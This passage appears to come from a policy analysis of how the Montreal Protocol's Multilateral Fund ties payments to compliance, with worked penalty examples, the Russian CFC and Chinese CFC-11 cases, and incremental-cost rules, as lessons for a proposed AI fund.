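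The World Bank was responsible for choosing the independent body that verified national consumption, after consulting the Chinese government. The Bank also ran the polyurethane foam plan and received $5.3 million in support costs for it, so it had a financial interest in the payments continuing. Using an outside verifier reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. The larger weakness is that national consumption was calculated from production records and official import and export figures, which leave out factories that make a chemical in secret, as the later case of illegal CFC-11 showed.

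### The penalty clause, worked through

If China missed a limit, it would "not be entitled to the Funding" on the agreed schedule. The Committee could restore the payments on a new timetable once China had met its overdue obligations. It could also permanently reduce the grant by "US $160 per ODP kg" of consumption above the limit, for each year in which China exceeded it.

Suppose China had exceeded its 2013 limit of 18,865.4 ODP tonnes by 100 tonnes, or 100,000 ODP kilograms. At $160 per ODP kilogram, the reduction would be $16 million. The overshoot is about half of 1% of the limit, but it would cost China almost half of the $32.4 million due in 2014. A second overshoot of the same size in 2014 would cost another $16 million.

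The appendix that sets the penalty rate does not cap the reduction. A cap equal to the tranche under request would have mattered only for an excess above about 202 ODP tonnes, where the penalty equals the whole 2014 payment. At an excess of about 452 ODP tonnes, or 2.4% over the limit, the penalty would have equaled all the money still to be paid.

China could also have lost the $16 million without breaking the treaty, because its limit under the agreement was 403.6 ODP tonnes lower than its treaty limit for 2013. The stricter limit lets the Committee impose a financial penalty before a country breaks international law.

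The rate is about twice the $80 per ODP kilogram that the grant paid on average. If a cut costs China what the grant pays for it, skipping 100 ODP tonnes of cuts saves $8 million and risks a $16 million reduction. The reduction alone then deters a breach only if *p* × *q* from the earlier formula, the chance that someone detects the breach and the Committee acts on it, is above 0.5. Independent verification keeps *p* fairly high for consumption that appears in the records. The suspension of other payments and the risk to future grants add to China's potential loss.

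*q* is less certain, because the clause says "may" and the Committee discusses every case. But once it decides on a penalty, that breach no longer blocks later tranches, which probably makes the Committee more willing to act.

### The same terms for a small country

Most Article 5 countries use much less of these chemicals and manufacture little or nothing with them. Under the scale that the Committee adopted in 2010, a hypothetical country that imports 10 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year (0.55 ODP tonnes) to refill old air conditioners could receive $51,700 for meeting the 2013 and 2015 targets, or $164,500 if it also committed to the 35% cut in 2020.

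In return, the government had to promise to reach those targets without asking for more money and to restrict imports of HCFC-based equipment if necessary. With each tranche request, it had to report on the previous year's activities and submit a work plan for the next. China made much the same promises but also agreed to factory inspections.

The penalty is much weaker for a country this small. After a 35% cut, the country may use 6.5 tonnes, so a 10% overshoot would be 0.65 tonnes, or about 36 ODP kilograms. At China's penalty rate of $160 per ODP kilogram, it would lose roughly $5,700, or 3.5% of its grant. A 10% overshoot by China in 2013 would have cost about $302 million, more than its whole grant. The penalty is weaker for the small country because the fund pays it about $855 for each ODP kilogram it gives up, more than five times the penalty. Withholding the next tranche is the more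 serious threat.

The chance of detection is also lower for countries with a baseline of 360 tonnes or less, because the 2010 rules required independent verification for only a 20% sample of them each year. Sampling is understandable, since a check on HFC consumption costs up to $30,000, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), and the smallest HFC grant is $135,000.

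The Committee changed the method for the HFC plans in May 2025. From 2026, its secretariat lists the small countries that have a tranche due the following year and have not yet received money for verification. Every small country should face a check at some point, which the old sample did not guarantee. But a country drops off the list after its check, and its government may conclude that another is unlikely.

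### Later stages and the HFC plans

China's agreement left 15,420 ODP tonnes, or 82% of its starting point, eligible for later funding. If China wanted help with those much larger cuts, it had a strong reason to meet its 2015 target, even though no payment in the first agreement depended on it. For the December 2025 meeting, China requested the fifth tranche of its second-stage plan for room air-conditioning factories and the eighth tranche of its servicing plan, according to EIA.

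Other countries have gone through the same sequence. A first stage took them to the 10% cut in 2015, or to 35% if they were small and chose to go that far. Later stages cover the steps up to 2030. EIA (2026) reviewed nine countries' requests to the June 2026 meeting for the first tranche of a second, third or fourth stage, all meant to end HCFC consumption by 2030. Each stage gives the Committee another set of payments it can withhold.

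Funding to phase out HCFCs will end when the phase-out does. By then, most countries will be partway through their HFC plans under the Kigali Amendment, whose limits keep tightening until the 2040s. The amount at stake is also growing. According to UNEP, the Protocol's expert panel estimated that the fund will need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029, compared with $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

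The Committee settled the rules for HFC plans in steps between 2023 and 2025. The cost rules determine how large a grant can be, and the 2023 decision also sets out what every plan must contain. A government has to commit to cutting HFC consumption by at least 10% without requesting further funding, and to restrict imports of HFC-based equipment "if feasible and if necessary". (The equivalent 2010 rule for HCFCs had only the condition "if necessary".) With each tranche request, it must report on what it did with the previous tranche and provide a work plan for the next. The plan must also name who is responsible for what, and explain how the work fits with the HCFC plan, since the same technicians and customs officers usually deal with both.

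In December 2024 the Committee adopted the cost guidelines and a standard HFC agreement, except for two appendices that depended on unfinished rules. In May 2025 it added a condition for countries that want money to remove HFCs from imported foam chemicals. They must promise to ban HFCs in foam-making by the time the last factory has converted. The ban keeps the cut in place after the payments end, if the government enforces it.

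HFC limits are set in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which measure warming instead of ozone damage. Many of the limits are loose. Of the 84 HFC plans approved by June 2026, 69 set a 2029 limit above the country's average use in 2020 to 2022, by EIA's count. Botswana's proposed limit was 114% above its average. The limits are loose because the treaty's formula adds 65% of a country's old HCFC baseline to its average HFC use, on the assumption that HFCs would replace the remaining HCFCs. From 2020 to 2022, countries were on average using only 41% of their HCFC baseline.

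The fund's secretariat reasonably replies that consumption might have grown faster without a plan, and that a limit that slows growth still avoids emissions. EIA accepts that some growth is legitimate, but points out that five of the eleven countries with new proposals in December 2025 had used less in 2024 than in the baseline years. For those countries, the check before each tranche is easy to pass, at least for now. Verification can show that a country kept within its limit, but not that the limit required any effort. The Committee does offer small users 20% more money if they promise to cut 10% from their actual average use. The extra money comes to $27,000 for the smallest users.

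Mexico's plan shows how a limit can rest on misleading data. The country's HFC imports jumped in 2022, largely because of two new importers, and the Committee could not tell whether Mexico needed that much. It asked Mexico to monitor consumption and report back when requesting its second tranche. The resulting analysis found that importers had been building up stocks. The pandemic had also made the 2020 and 2021 figures unrepresentative, and unusual exports and delays with a new quota system distorted the 2023 and 2024 figures. EIA wanted the Committee to revisit Mexico's limits once it had the 2025 data.

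### How often payments come late, shrink or stop

Late payments are common. UNEP reports that governments and agencies submitted 44 of 70, 25 of 55 and 18 of 32 due tranches on time at the three Committee meetings between November 2009 and July 2010. That is 55% overall, although a tranche that missed one meeting may be counted again at the next.

Slow work seems to be the usual cause of late payments. A country can keep its consumption well below the limit and still wait for money because it has used too little of the last payment. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2016) describes countries asking for two or more tranches at one meeting because of accumulated delays, though some small countries did so to buy equipment efficiently. The Committee called for approved tranches to be carried out on time and cited existing rules that 20% of the last tranche must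 be disbursed before the next is released and at least 10% of the servicing money must be held until the final tranche.

The delays have continued. The Committee sent letters about late tranches after its December 2024 and May 2025 meetings. The agencies said the delays would not affect compliance, and nothing indicated that any of the countries had exceeded its treaty limits.

Formal penalties are much rarer. In the same three meetings of 2009 and 2010, the Committee applied the penalty clause once, for non-compliance. It also postponed projects for North Korea, because communication with the country's ozone office was poor and the agencies kept having trouble sending money there. Neither problem had to do with consumption. In the year to May 2025, the Committee approved 369 projects and activities worth $153 million, and the requests it postponed or turned down were mostly for preparing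 projects.

There have been few penalties, probably mainly because countries keep their limits, though the Committee may also be lenient. Nearly all Article 5 countries have met their treaty targets. A count of formal penalties still understates how often the conditions have an effect. A government that knows it will fail the check has little reason to request its tranche, so it goes without the money, but the tranche counts as late instead of refused.

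Some recent cases suggest leniency, or at least patience. By June 2026, 44 of the 144 countries that had to report their 2025 consumption had not done so, and EIA found that 12 of the 44 had still requested money. A missing report should be the easiest breach to act on, since nobody disputes the facts.

In other cases the Committee has no payment to hold back, because the tranche system works only on countries that have already agreed to a plan. The Central African Republic used about 54% more HCFCs in 2025 than its treaty limit allows, but it has no approved HCFC plan for the steps it has missed. Mali's HFC consumption in 2024 was more than four times its limit, and it has no HFC plan. For such countries the Protocol relies on its separate non-compliance procedure.

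### Outside assessments of the system

The most thorough outside review is *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020) by MOPAN, a network of 19 governments that assess the international organisations they fund. MOPAN read 64 documents, interviewed staff at the secretariat and the four agencies, and surveyed partners in 26 countries. It counted regular reporting and independent verification before each tranche among the fund's main strengths. It also credited the fund's clear long-term targets and its small, expert staff, who examine proposals closely and have worked with the same people for years.

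The reviewers' criticisms included slow programmes, burdensome reporting and documents that outsiders find hard to follow. Project proposals did not explicitly analyse the risks that could later undo a cut, and the reviewers wanted the fund to do more to verify that its results last. This weakness is predictable because the fund checks consumption in order to release money.

They also found that the fund monitors training and institution-building less well than factory conversions. Its strictest checks apply to a quantity that people can weigh. The weaker monitoring matters for an AI fund because training and institutions are most of what Guterres proposes to pay for.

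EIA also has doubts about the reported quantities. HCFC production in Article 5 countries has exceeded their consumption every year since 2014, and the surplus now totals 19,976 ODP tonnes, enough for 1.7 years of use at the 2025 limit. Some of it may be in stock or have gone to other countries legally, so it is not proof of cheating, but it could supply illegal trade. Argentina, India and Mexico reported releasing no HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Recent studies have found measurable emissions even at plants with the best equipment, and EIA has asked the Committee to find out how the three countries arrived at zero.

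## What happened when countries broke the ozone rules

Delaying or refusing a payment matters only to a country that has an agreement with the Multilateral Fund and wants the money. The Montreal Protocol's two broader sanctions are a ban on trade with countries outside the treaty and a procedure for members that miss their limits. Russia tested both when it failed to phase out CFCs on time in 1996. A harder case came after 2012, when foam makers in China were using newly made, unrecorded CFC-11.

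### The ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 of the Protocol forbids members to trade in controlled substances with countries that have not joined. The ban also covers listed products that contain the substances, such as refrigerators. Members could extend it to goods made with the substances but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993, governments decided that this extension was not yet feasible but kept the power to make it later (Werksman, *Compliance and Transition*, 1996).

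Without the trade ban, a CFC maker could move to a country outside the treaty and keep selling to members. The ban also makes staying outside expensive, and the economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this explains much of the treaty's success. Suppose a country would save $10 million a year by staying out and using CFCs, but would lose $2 million a year in trade for each main trading partner that had joined. If three partners had joined, it would lose $6 million and do better outside. If six had joined, it would lose $12 million and do better to join, which would raise the cost of staying out for its own trading partners. Once enough countries have joined, the rest join out of self-interest, and members rarely have to apply the ban. Every UN member state had joined by 2009.

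In the formula for compliance leverage, the trade ban adds to *L*, the losses other than the fund's money. Unlike *M*, this loss does not shrink as the fund pays out. But the ban applies to non-members, so a member that cheats loses trade only if the other members decide to suspend its rights.

A country can also be a member for some chemicals and an outsider for others, because each amendment needs its own ratification. In 2009 Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs to a country that had not accepted the HCFC rules, which counted as trade with a non-member. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27* records that the members took no further action, because Russia had since tightened its controls. (The Ozone Secretariat is the UN office that serves the treaty.)

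### The non-compliance procedure

Members must report their production, imports and exports of controlled substances every year. A case can start when the Secretariat notices a problem in these reports, when one member complains about another, or when a country reports itself. The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, which has ten member governments and is separate from the fund's Executive Committee.

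The Implementation Committee questions the country and usually asks for an action plan with dates for returning to compliance. It can only make recommendations, and the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly assembly of all members, makes the decisions. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists what the Meeting can do: offer help with data, technology or money; issue a caution; or suspend "specific rights and privileges", including those on trade and funding.

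Countries still commonly report their own breaches. In 2025 Israel reported that it had exceeded its 2024 HCFC limit of 1.6 ODP tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*. It was working on an action plan but did not have time to submit it before the Implementation Committee met.

The early cases were mostly about missing data. In *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996), the political scientist David Victor counted 16 cases in which the Implementation Committee invited a government to explain why it had not reported its data. Half of the governments it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. Embarrassment seems to have been enough to get governments to comply when complying was easy.

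Mauritania submitted its baseline data only after its funding was threatened. Members had agreed in 1994 to cut off funding to countries that failed to supply these data in time, and the Implementation Committee recommended withdrawing Mauritania's Article 5 status, on which its funding depended. The data arrived within days. This is a single case about paperwork, but it shows how quickly a government can act when the penalty is specific and imminent.

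Victor also explains why members did not give the Implementation Committee stronger powers. Many developing countries had joined to avoid the trade ban, without knowing how they would meet their limits, and the treaty did not let them opt out of any part of it. They were wary of a body that could punish them if the promised money fell short. Victor thought members should use the threat of cutting funding sparingly, because a group of countries that lost funding might leave the treaty and make the chemicals outside it.

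### Russia and its neighbours, 1994 to 2004

The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in 1988, and Russia accepted its stricter London rules in January 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up. Because Russia counted as a developed country, it had to end CFC production and consumption by 1 January 1996 and could not apply to the Multilateral Fund. By April 1996 it owed the fund more than $54 million in contributions.

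Russia was also one of the largest producers of ozone-depleting substances. In 1992 it produced 74,513 ODP tonnes of the main ones, about 10% of the world total, and consumed 48,929 ODP tonnes, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004).

Russia warned the other members in October 1994 that it might miss the deadline. In May 1995 it made a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, and asked for up to five more years. Russia had stayed within its limits until then, but by its own account only because its industry had collapsed. The Implementation Committee treated the statement as a self-report, which opened a formal case.

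Russia argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the original treaty, and that the collapse of the Soviet state was an event beyond its control. It also complained that it was now poorer than many of the countries it had to help. Neither Russia nor the other members pursued the legal arguments far. Werksman concludes that Russia used them to win sympathy and did not intend to leave the treaty.

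The Meeting of the Parties decided the case in Vienna in December 1995. It gave Russia no new deadline, but accepted that the phase-out would be gradual and need outside money. It also restricted Russia's exports. Under *Decision VII/18*, Russia could keep supplying Belarus, Ukraine and other industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if it made sure they did not resell the chemicals. The decision implied, but did not state, a ban on exports to other developed countries.

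Russia objected that the members had gone straight to the harshest measure, and demanded a vote. The Secretariat replied that, under the treaty's usual practice, a single objection did not prevent a consensus. This rule, which Werksman calls "consensus minus one", let the members restrict a country's trade without its agreement. Russia reserved the right to reconsider its policy towards the Protocol but did not leave it. By July 1996 it had stopped exporting to developed countries outside the Commonwealth, according to a later decision published by the Ozone Secretariat.

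Trade was one reason for Russia to stay in the treaty. Developing countries could still legally buy CFCs, and Werksman points out that Russia could have lost this market by leaving. Russia also depended on the goodwill of Western governments, which were about to pay for much of its phase-out.

The money came from the Global Environment Facility, through a World Bank project, and the members tied it to Russia's conduct. If questions arose about Russia's reports or actions, Russia would have to settle them with the Implementation Committee to be paid. The Facility planned to spend $60 million in three tranches, and approved the second on condition that the Secretariat had received satisfactory answers to questions about Russia's compliance. In late 1996 the Meeting found Russia formally in breach and kept payments conditional, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25*.

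According to the Ozone Secretariat, Russia's CFC consumption fell 41%, from 20,990 ODP tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. The grant took effect only on 29 September 1996, so the project can have caused little of that fall.

Russia's production of ozone-depleting substances rose from 14,196 ODP tonnes in 1998 to 18,778 in 1999 and 28,975 in 2000, although Russia had promised in 1998 to stop by June 2000. The factories had buyers and no reason to stop without compensation. The World Bank found that the supply of cheap CFCs also made Russian users reluctant to switch to alternatives, so it set up a separate scheme to pay producers to close.

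Ten governments and the Global Environment Facility contributed $26.2 million, most of which went to seven companies. The environmental news service edie reported in *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* that the companies received the money once the closures were confirmed, and that the World Bank would monitor the sites for another five years. Production stopped at the end of 2000, and the plants had closed permanently by mid-2001. The scheme cost about 90 cents for each ODP kilogram of the last year's output. The prospect of compensation may have encouraged the factories to keep running until the end of 2000, though nobody seems to have shown that it did.

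Russia stopped producing CFCs five years after the treaty deadline, about as much extra time as it had asked for. It kept small exempted uses in medical aerosols and aerospace.

The project held back more of its money than China's HCFC agreement later did. Of the $52.4 million it eventually spent, 12% was in the first tranche, 36% in the second and 52% in the third. The last tranche was the largest partly by luck, because some early projects shrank or failed and the savings moved into it.

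Leverage over the government still faded. The World Bank blamed slow decisions by Russia's environment ministry between 2001 and 2003 for most of the loss of about $7.7 million that could have paid for further work. By then the factories had closed, and the ministry had little left to gain. The World Bank's team also wanted to recover part of an $821,000 grant to a medical aerosol company, which had installed the new equipment but planned to keep using CFCs in it. The grant agreement allowed this recovery, but it is unclear whether Russia repaid anything.

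Results elsewhere in the region were uneven. Ukraine received $23.2 million and promised to end most consumption by 2002. The members refused its request to go on importing CFCs for refrigerator repairs until 2010. Ukraine largely kept its promise, apart from exempted imports for medical aerosols until 2005.

Kazakhstan, which joined the Protocol only in 1998, received $5.4 million from the Global Environment Facility (GEF). According to *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009), by the Facility's own Evaluation Office, the project achieved 83% of its target. But Kazakhstan later resumed imports of methyl bromide, a fumigant it had promised to give up, and exceeded its HCFC limit every year from 2004 to 2007. After the funded work ended in 2005, the Facility approved more money for the country's ozone office, but the money took two and a half years to arrive.

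In the Russian case, the Executive Committee had no payments to cut, delay or recover. The Global Environment Facility made its payments conditional and postponed some approvals, mainly because developing countries objected that former Soviet states were drawing on the Facility while failing to pay into the Multilateral Fund.

Russia's breach was easy to detect because Russia announced it more than a year in advance. Governments have reason to report their own breaches if doing so brings help. Self-reporting worked less well against smuggling. By one estimate that Werksman cites, illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the Union's entire legal production limit for that year.

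### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 was the standard gas for making insulating foam. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, and China reported that it had ended ordinary CFC production in 2007. By 2010, reported production worldwide was close to zero.

Scientists can check countries' reports by measuring the atmosphere. CFC-11 survives there for roughly 50 years, so without new emissions its concentration would fall by about 2% a year. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, which slows the fall. If the fall slows further, either emissions have risen or the atmosphere is destroying the gas more slowly.

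In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 was steady from 2002 to 2012, then slowed by about half. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year (give or take 5,000), or 25%. Their more detailed models indicated that changes in atmospheric circulation might explain up to half of this increase. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. Measurements of air reaching Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

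Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source of the new emissions in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used stations on islands in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China, and ran weather models backwards to find where polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The researchers could not locate the rest of the global rise because large parts of the world have no station close enough.

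Evidence from the ground was consistent with this. In 2018 EIA reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. The companies said it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. Tighter limits on HCFC-141b, the usual replacement, may also have encouraged its use.

China's environment ministry inspected more than 1,000 companies that year and reported finding only about ten that used CFC-11. Those companies could not have produced emissions on this scale. China also closed illegal production sites, set up new testing laboratories and began to prosecute offenders, but it never accepted the full estimate.

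Whatever the exact cause, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their 2008–2012 level, Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, which accounted for around 60% of the global drop. The timing suggests that publicity and inspections worked, although neither study could separate their effects.

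The Executive Committee does not appear to have cut any grant to China over CFC-11 or recovered money from earlier grants. It asked China to report on how it monitored and enforced the ban. The Committee may have taken longer to decide on some requests, but China kept receiving money for its HCFC plans. No government seems to have filed a complaint under the non-compliance procedure, and the Meeting of the Parties did not declare China in breach. The Meeting asked its scientific panels for more information and discussed how to strengthen monitoring.

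At the penalty rate in China's HCFC agreement, an extra 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would cost $1.1 billion a year, four times the whole grant. That figure counts only the gas that escaped, not the larger amount sealed in foam. The rate was high enough, but the penalty applied to HCFCs, and the CFC agreements had ended. The Executive Committee would also have needed proof of how much China had produced, and the atmospheric studies gave only a range.

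The fund's own verification programme also missed the breach. It would probably have done so even if it had continued, because it relied on official records and visits to known factories. Atmospheric measurements detected the breach because emissions from every factory mix in the same air, but the rise in emissions had lasted about five years before anyone published it, and identifying a source region took another year.

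### Money, trade restrictions and cheap substitutes

Rich countries had good reason to comply without being paid or threatened. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even acting alone, the country would have gained far more than it spent. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced the same year that it would stop making them. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that early cuts in CFC emissions were in line with what governments would have done voluntarily, and that the treaty largely formalized what they already intended to do.

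This argument is weaker for individual companies. Russian factories doubled their output in the two years before they closed, and Chinese foam makers went back to a banned gas years after the substitutes had become standard. Substitutes were cheap enough for governments to accept a ban, but some factories would still not obey one without enforcement.

They also do not explain why poorer countries joined. Victor attributes the high membership among developing countries mainly to the combination of the trade ban and the Multilateral Fund. The timing suggests that the money mattered to some extent, because the 1987 treaty already contained the ban, yet China and India stayed out until governments had agreed to create the fund. Barrett's supporters can reply that the ban had barely started when the two countries joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, but did not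 have to stop exporting to them until 1993, after both countries had joined. Barrett himself saw payments as necessary for developing countries and the trade ban as the way to make sure that everyone took part.

Nearly every country joined, so too few outsiders remain to show how much the ban harmed them. Russia is the closest thing to a direct test. It objected to restrictions on its exports but accepted them and remained a member, though it was also expecting a large grant.

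The evidence on the effect of funding is better, but mixed. The 18 former Soviet and eastern European countries that the Global Environment Facility (GEF) supported consumed about 304,000 ODP tonnes in 1986, 21,000 in 1996 and 1,665 in 2007. About 94% of the fall had happened by 1996, when Russia's project was only starting, and the GEF Evaluation Office attributes much of the early decline to economic collapse. It credits the Facility with removing about 19,000 tonnes of the remainder. In the four countries it studied most closely, consumption had tended to rise and fall with national income before the projects, but afterwards it fell while incomes grew. The office concluded that the funding had probably broken this link. But the countries also had deadlines to meet in the same years, and there was no comparison group without funding.

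The evaluators made a similar comparison for developing countries that the Multilateral Fund supported. In Brazil, consumption started to fall in about 2000, nine years after the first funding but just as the treaty's freeze took effect. In Cameroon, it also took about nine years to start falling. The evaluators attributed both falls mainly to the treaty's limits. In Egypt, consumption fell steadily from two years after funding began, long before the limits required it, and the evaluators thought the money was the main cause. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that grants often prepare a country to comply, while the deadline determines when it does.

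On this evidence, the trade ban and the money brought poorer countries into the treaty, and cheap substitutes kept the cost of both low. Probably none of the three would have been enough alone. An AI fund would start with only the money, unless its contributors were also willing to make access to chips or models depend on the fund's conditions.

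## Paying only for what would not have happened anyway

Some factories would have given up ozone-depleting gases without help, because the substitutes were cheap. A grant to one of them has no project additionality. Nobody can observe what a factory would have done without its grant, so the Multilateral Fund mostly looks at when the company installed its equipment, what the replacement costs, and how many kilograms of gas the factory uses.

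### How the Multilateral Fund calculates incremental cost

In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on the costs that the Protocol's fund may pay, which appear in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*. For a factory, they include new equipment, patents, retraining, research to adapt the technology to local conditions, and more expensive raw materials. The fund can also compensate a company that closes a plant early without replacing it.

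Reviewers must look for the most cost-effective option, avoid paying for the same item twice, and take savings into account. The fund covers higher running costs only for a transition period. For a CFC-era project at a Nigerian refrigerator factory, UNIDO (the UN Industrial Development Organization) budgeted $532,450 for investment and $2,822 for six months of extra running costs.

The list is both an accounting rule and a political agreement. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/18* records that India and Malaysia proposed changes to it in 1994. The Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Multilateral Fund* also lets a developing country ask the fund for all its agreed incremental costs without first finding a second funder.

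A company could exploit these rules by building a factory that uses the old gas and then asking for money to convert it. To prevent this, the fund does not pay to convert equipment installed after a cut-off date. For HCFCs the date was 21 September 2007, when governments agreed to speed up the phase-out, so companies had no time to react. For HFCs it is 1 January 2020 for most developing countries and 1 January 2024 for a group of ten that includes India and Saudi Arabia, according to UNEP. Governments agreed in October 2016 to cut HFCs, so companies had more than three years to install HFC equipment that the fund might later pay to replace. The later dates do have a justification, because many factories were still switching to HFCs as a result of the HCFC phase-out.

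The fund also limits how much it will pay per kilogram of yearly HFC use that a factory gives up. The running costs in the last column count towards the overall ceiling.

| Type of factory | Overall ceiling per kg | Limit on extra running costs per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic refrigerators | $13.76 | $5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | $16.50 | $5.50 |
| Home air conditioners | $13.60 | $7.60 |
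| Commercial air conditioning | $15.00 | $7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | $9.00 | $5.20 |

Small firms can get more, because equipment costs them more per kilogram. The ceiling is 32% higher for refrigeration and air-conditioning firms that use 15 tonnes or less, and 40% higher for foam firms that use 20 tonnes or less. A refrigeration or air-conditioning firm doesn't count as small if a multinational owns any part of it or if it makes more than 40,000 units a year.

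After each project, the fund subtracts the amount removed from the country's remaining eligible consumption, as it did in China's HCFC agreement.

### Two factory conversions in numbers

Suppose a locally owned factory uses 100 tonnes of HFC-134a a year to make domestic refrigerators and wants to switch to isobutane, a flammable gas that hardly warms the climate. The factory installed one of its lines, which uses 20 tonnes a year, in 2022. That was after the cut-off date, so only the other 80 tonnes are eligible for funding.

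New charging machines, gas detectors and ventilation for the eligible lines cost $900,000. Suitable compressors add $400,000 to running costs during the transition period, but the factory saves $80,000 on refrigerant. The net running cost is $320,000, or $4 per kilogram, within the limit of $5.75. The total incremental cost is $1.22 million.

The ceiling is 80,000 kg × $13.76, or $1,100,800. The fund pays that amount, and the company pays the other $119,200 and the cost of converting its newest line. The fund then subtracts 80 tonnes, equivalent to 114,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, from the country's eligible consumption. If investors from a developed country owned a quarter of the company, the grant would fall by about a quarter.

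None of these steps establishes whether the company would have switched anyway. The case of Induglob, a refrigerator maker in Ecuador, shows why that matters. In 1998 it replaced CFC-12 with HFC-134a, with help from the fund. In 2018 it converted one line from HFC-134a to isobutane with its own money, cutting its HFC-134a use by 16.33 tonnes a year, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Ecuador sets a green standard in refrigeration manufacturing* (2025). Four years later the fund agreed to pay to convert a second line, which used 10.42 tonnes.

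The grant was $267,885, plus $18,752 for UNIDO's costs, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Decision 91/59* (2022). That is about $25.70 per kilogram. Under the ceilings adopted two years later, the grant for the line would have been about $143,000 as a domestic refrigerator project, or at most $227,000 as a small commercial one. The Executive Committee said the amount would not set a precedent.

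Induglob had already paid for a similar conversion, so it might have converted the second line without a grant. But the second line also made commercial units, which were to use propane, and converting it may have been less profitable. The company also paid part of the cost. In return for the grant, Ecuador promised to ban HFC-134a in domestic refrigerators and stand-alone commercial units once the line was ready. The ban covers other manufacturers and importers, so the grant may have reduced HFC-134a use beyond Induglob's factory.

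A manager at the company told UNIDO that the new machinery on the second line had also automated processes and raised productivity. If so, part of the grant paid for modernisation, which is why the Committee asked for a report on any savings.

Paying only for additional cuts can also penalise a company that acts early. Induglob received nothing for the 16.33 tonnes it removed at its own expense. The HFC rules soften this for some firms. Companies that took up HFCs with the fund's help, or with their own money before 2025, can still get a grant to give them up.

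The rules sometimes require applicants to explain what would happen without a grant. Since May 2025, applications to fund energy efficiency at factories built after the cut-off date must explain why the country could not achieve stricter energy standards without the money. Small countries must likewise show that they need a standard grant to reach their target. A government can write a plausible answer in either case, and nobody can check it against what would have happened.

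Baselines can also count cuts that nobody has to make. In its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) expects China and India to need no investment money for cutting HFC production in 2027 to 2029, because both already produce well below their limits. But TEAP treats the HCFC part of each country's HFC baseline as consumption that the fund would pay to cut. Many countries have never used that much, so the estimate may include money for cutting consumption that never existed.

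In July 2026 the Multilateral Fund added loans to its grants, with about $22 million for Thailand and a similar sum for Colombia, Ghana and Jordan together. Repayments finance new energy-efficiency projects (*Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, Multilateral Fund, 2026). If a borrower would have bought the efficient equipment anyway, the fund loses less than it would on a grant, because the borrower repays most of the money.

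### The Global Environment Facility and the Green Climate Fund

The 1992 climate convention promised developing countries the "agreed full incremental costs" of certain measures but gave no method for calculating them. Two years later, negotiators were still studying the phrase, according to a United Nations progress report. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that negotiators on the biodiversity convention asked their secretariat to define the same idea and draw up a list, based partly on the Multilateral Fund's experience.

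The idea is harder to apply to climate projects. The baseline for a refrigerator factory is obvious, since it is the same factory using the old gas, but a wind farm might replace several things. Suppose the wind farm costs $100 million. If the country would otherwise have built a coal plant for $80 million, the incremental cost is $20 million. If it would have built a gas plant for $90 million, the incremental cost is $10 million, and if it would have built the wind farm anyway, it is zero. The fund has to guess at the country's energy policy, which the government asking for money knows better than the fund does.

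The Global Environment Facility originally required applicants to make this kind of calculation. In 2006 its Evaluation Office found that staff and applicants were confused about incremental cost, that most project documents did not meet the requirements, and that the calculations added little to project design. The Facility replaced them in 2007 with "incremental reasoning", a written comparison of what would happen with and without its money. In 2018 its evaluators widened the idea to include changes in laws, institutions and investment. The wider definition probably describes the Facility's influence better, but it makes that influence harder to quantify and easier to claim.

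The Green Climate Fund can pay either full or incremental costs. Under its investment guidelines, its money should not displace investment that would have happened anyway, but the guidelines set no ceilings like the Multilateral Fund's. What would have happened anyway is especially hard to judge for adaptation projects, because poor communities would need wells and roads even in a stable climate. In 2017 the Board turned down a drought project in Ethiopia that some members regarded as ordinary development, then approved a smaller version later that year.

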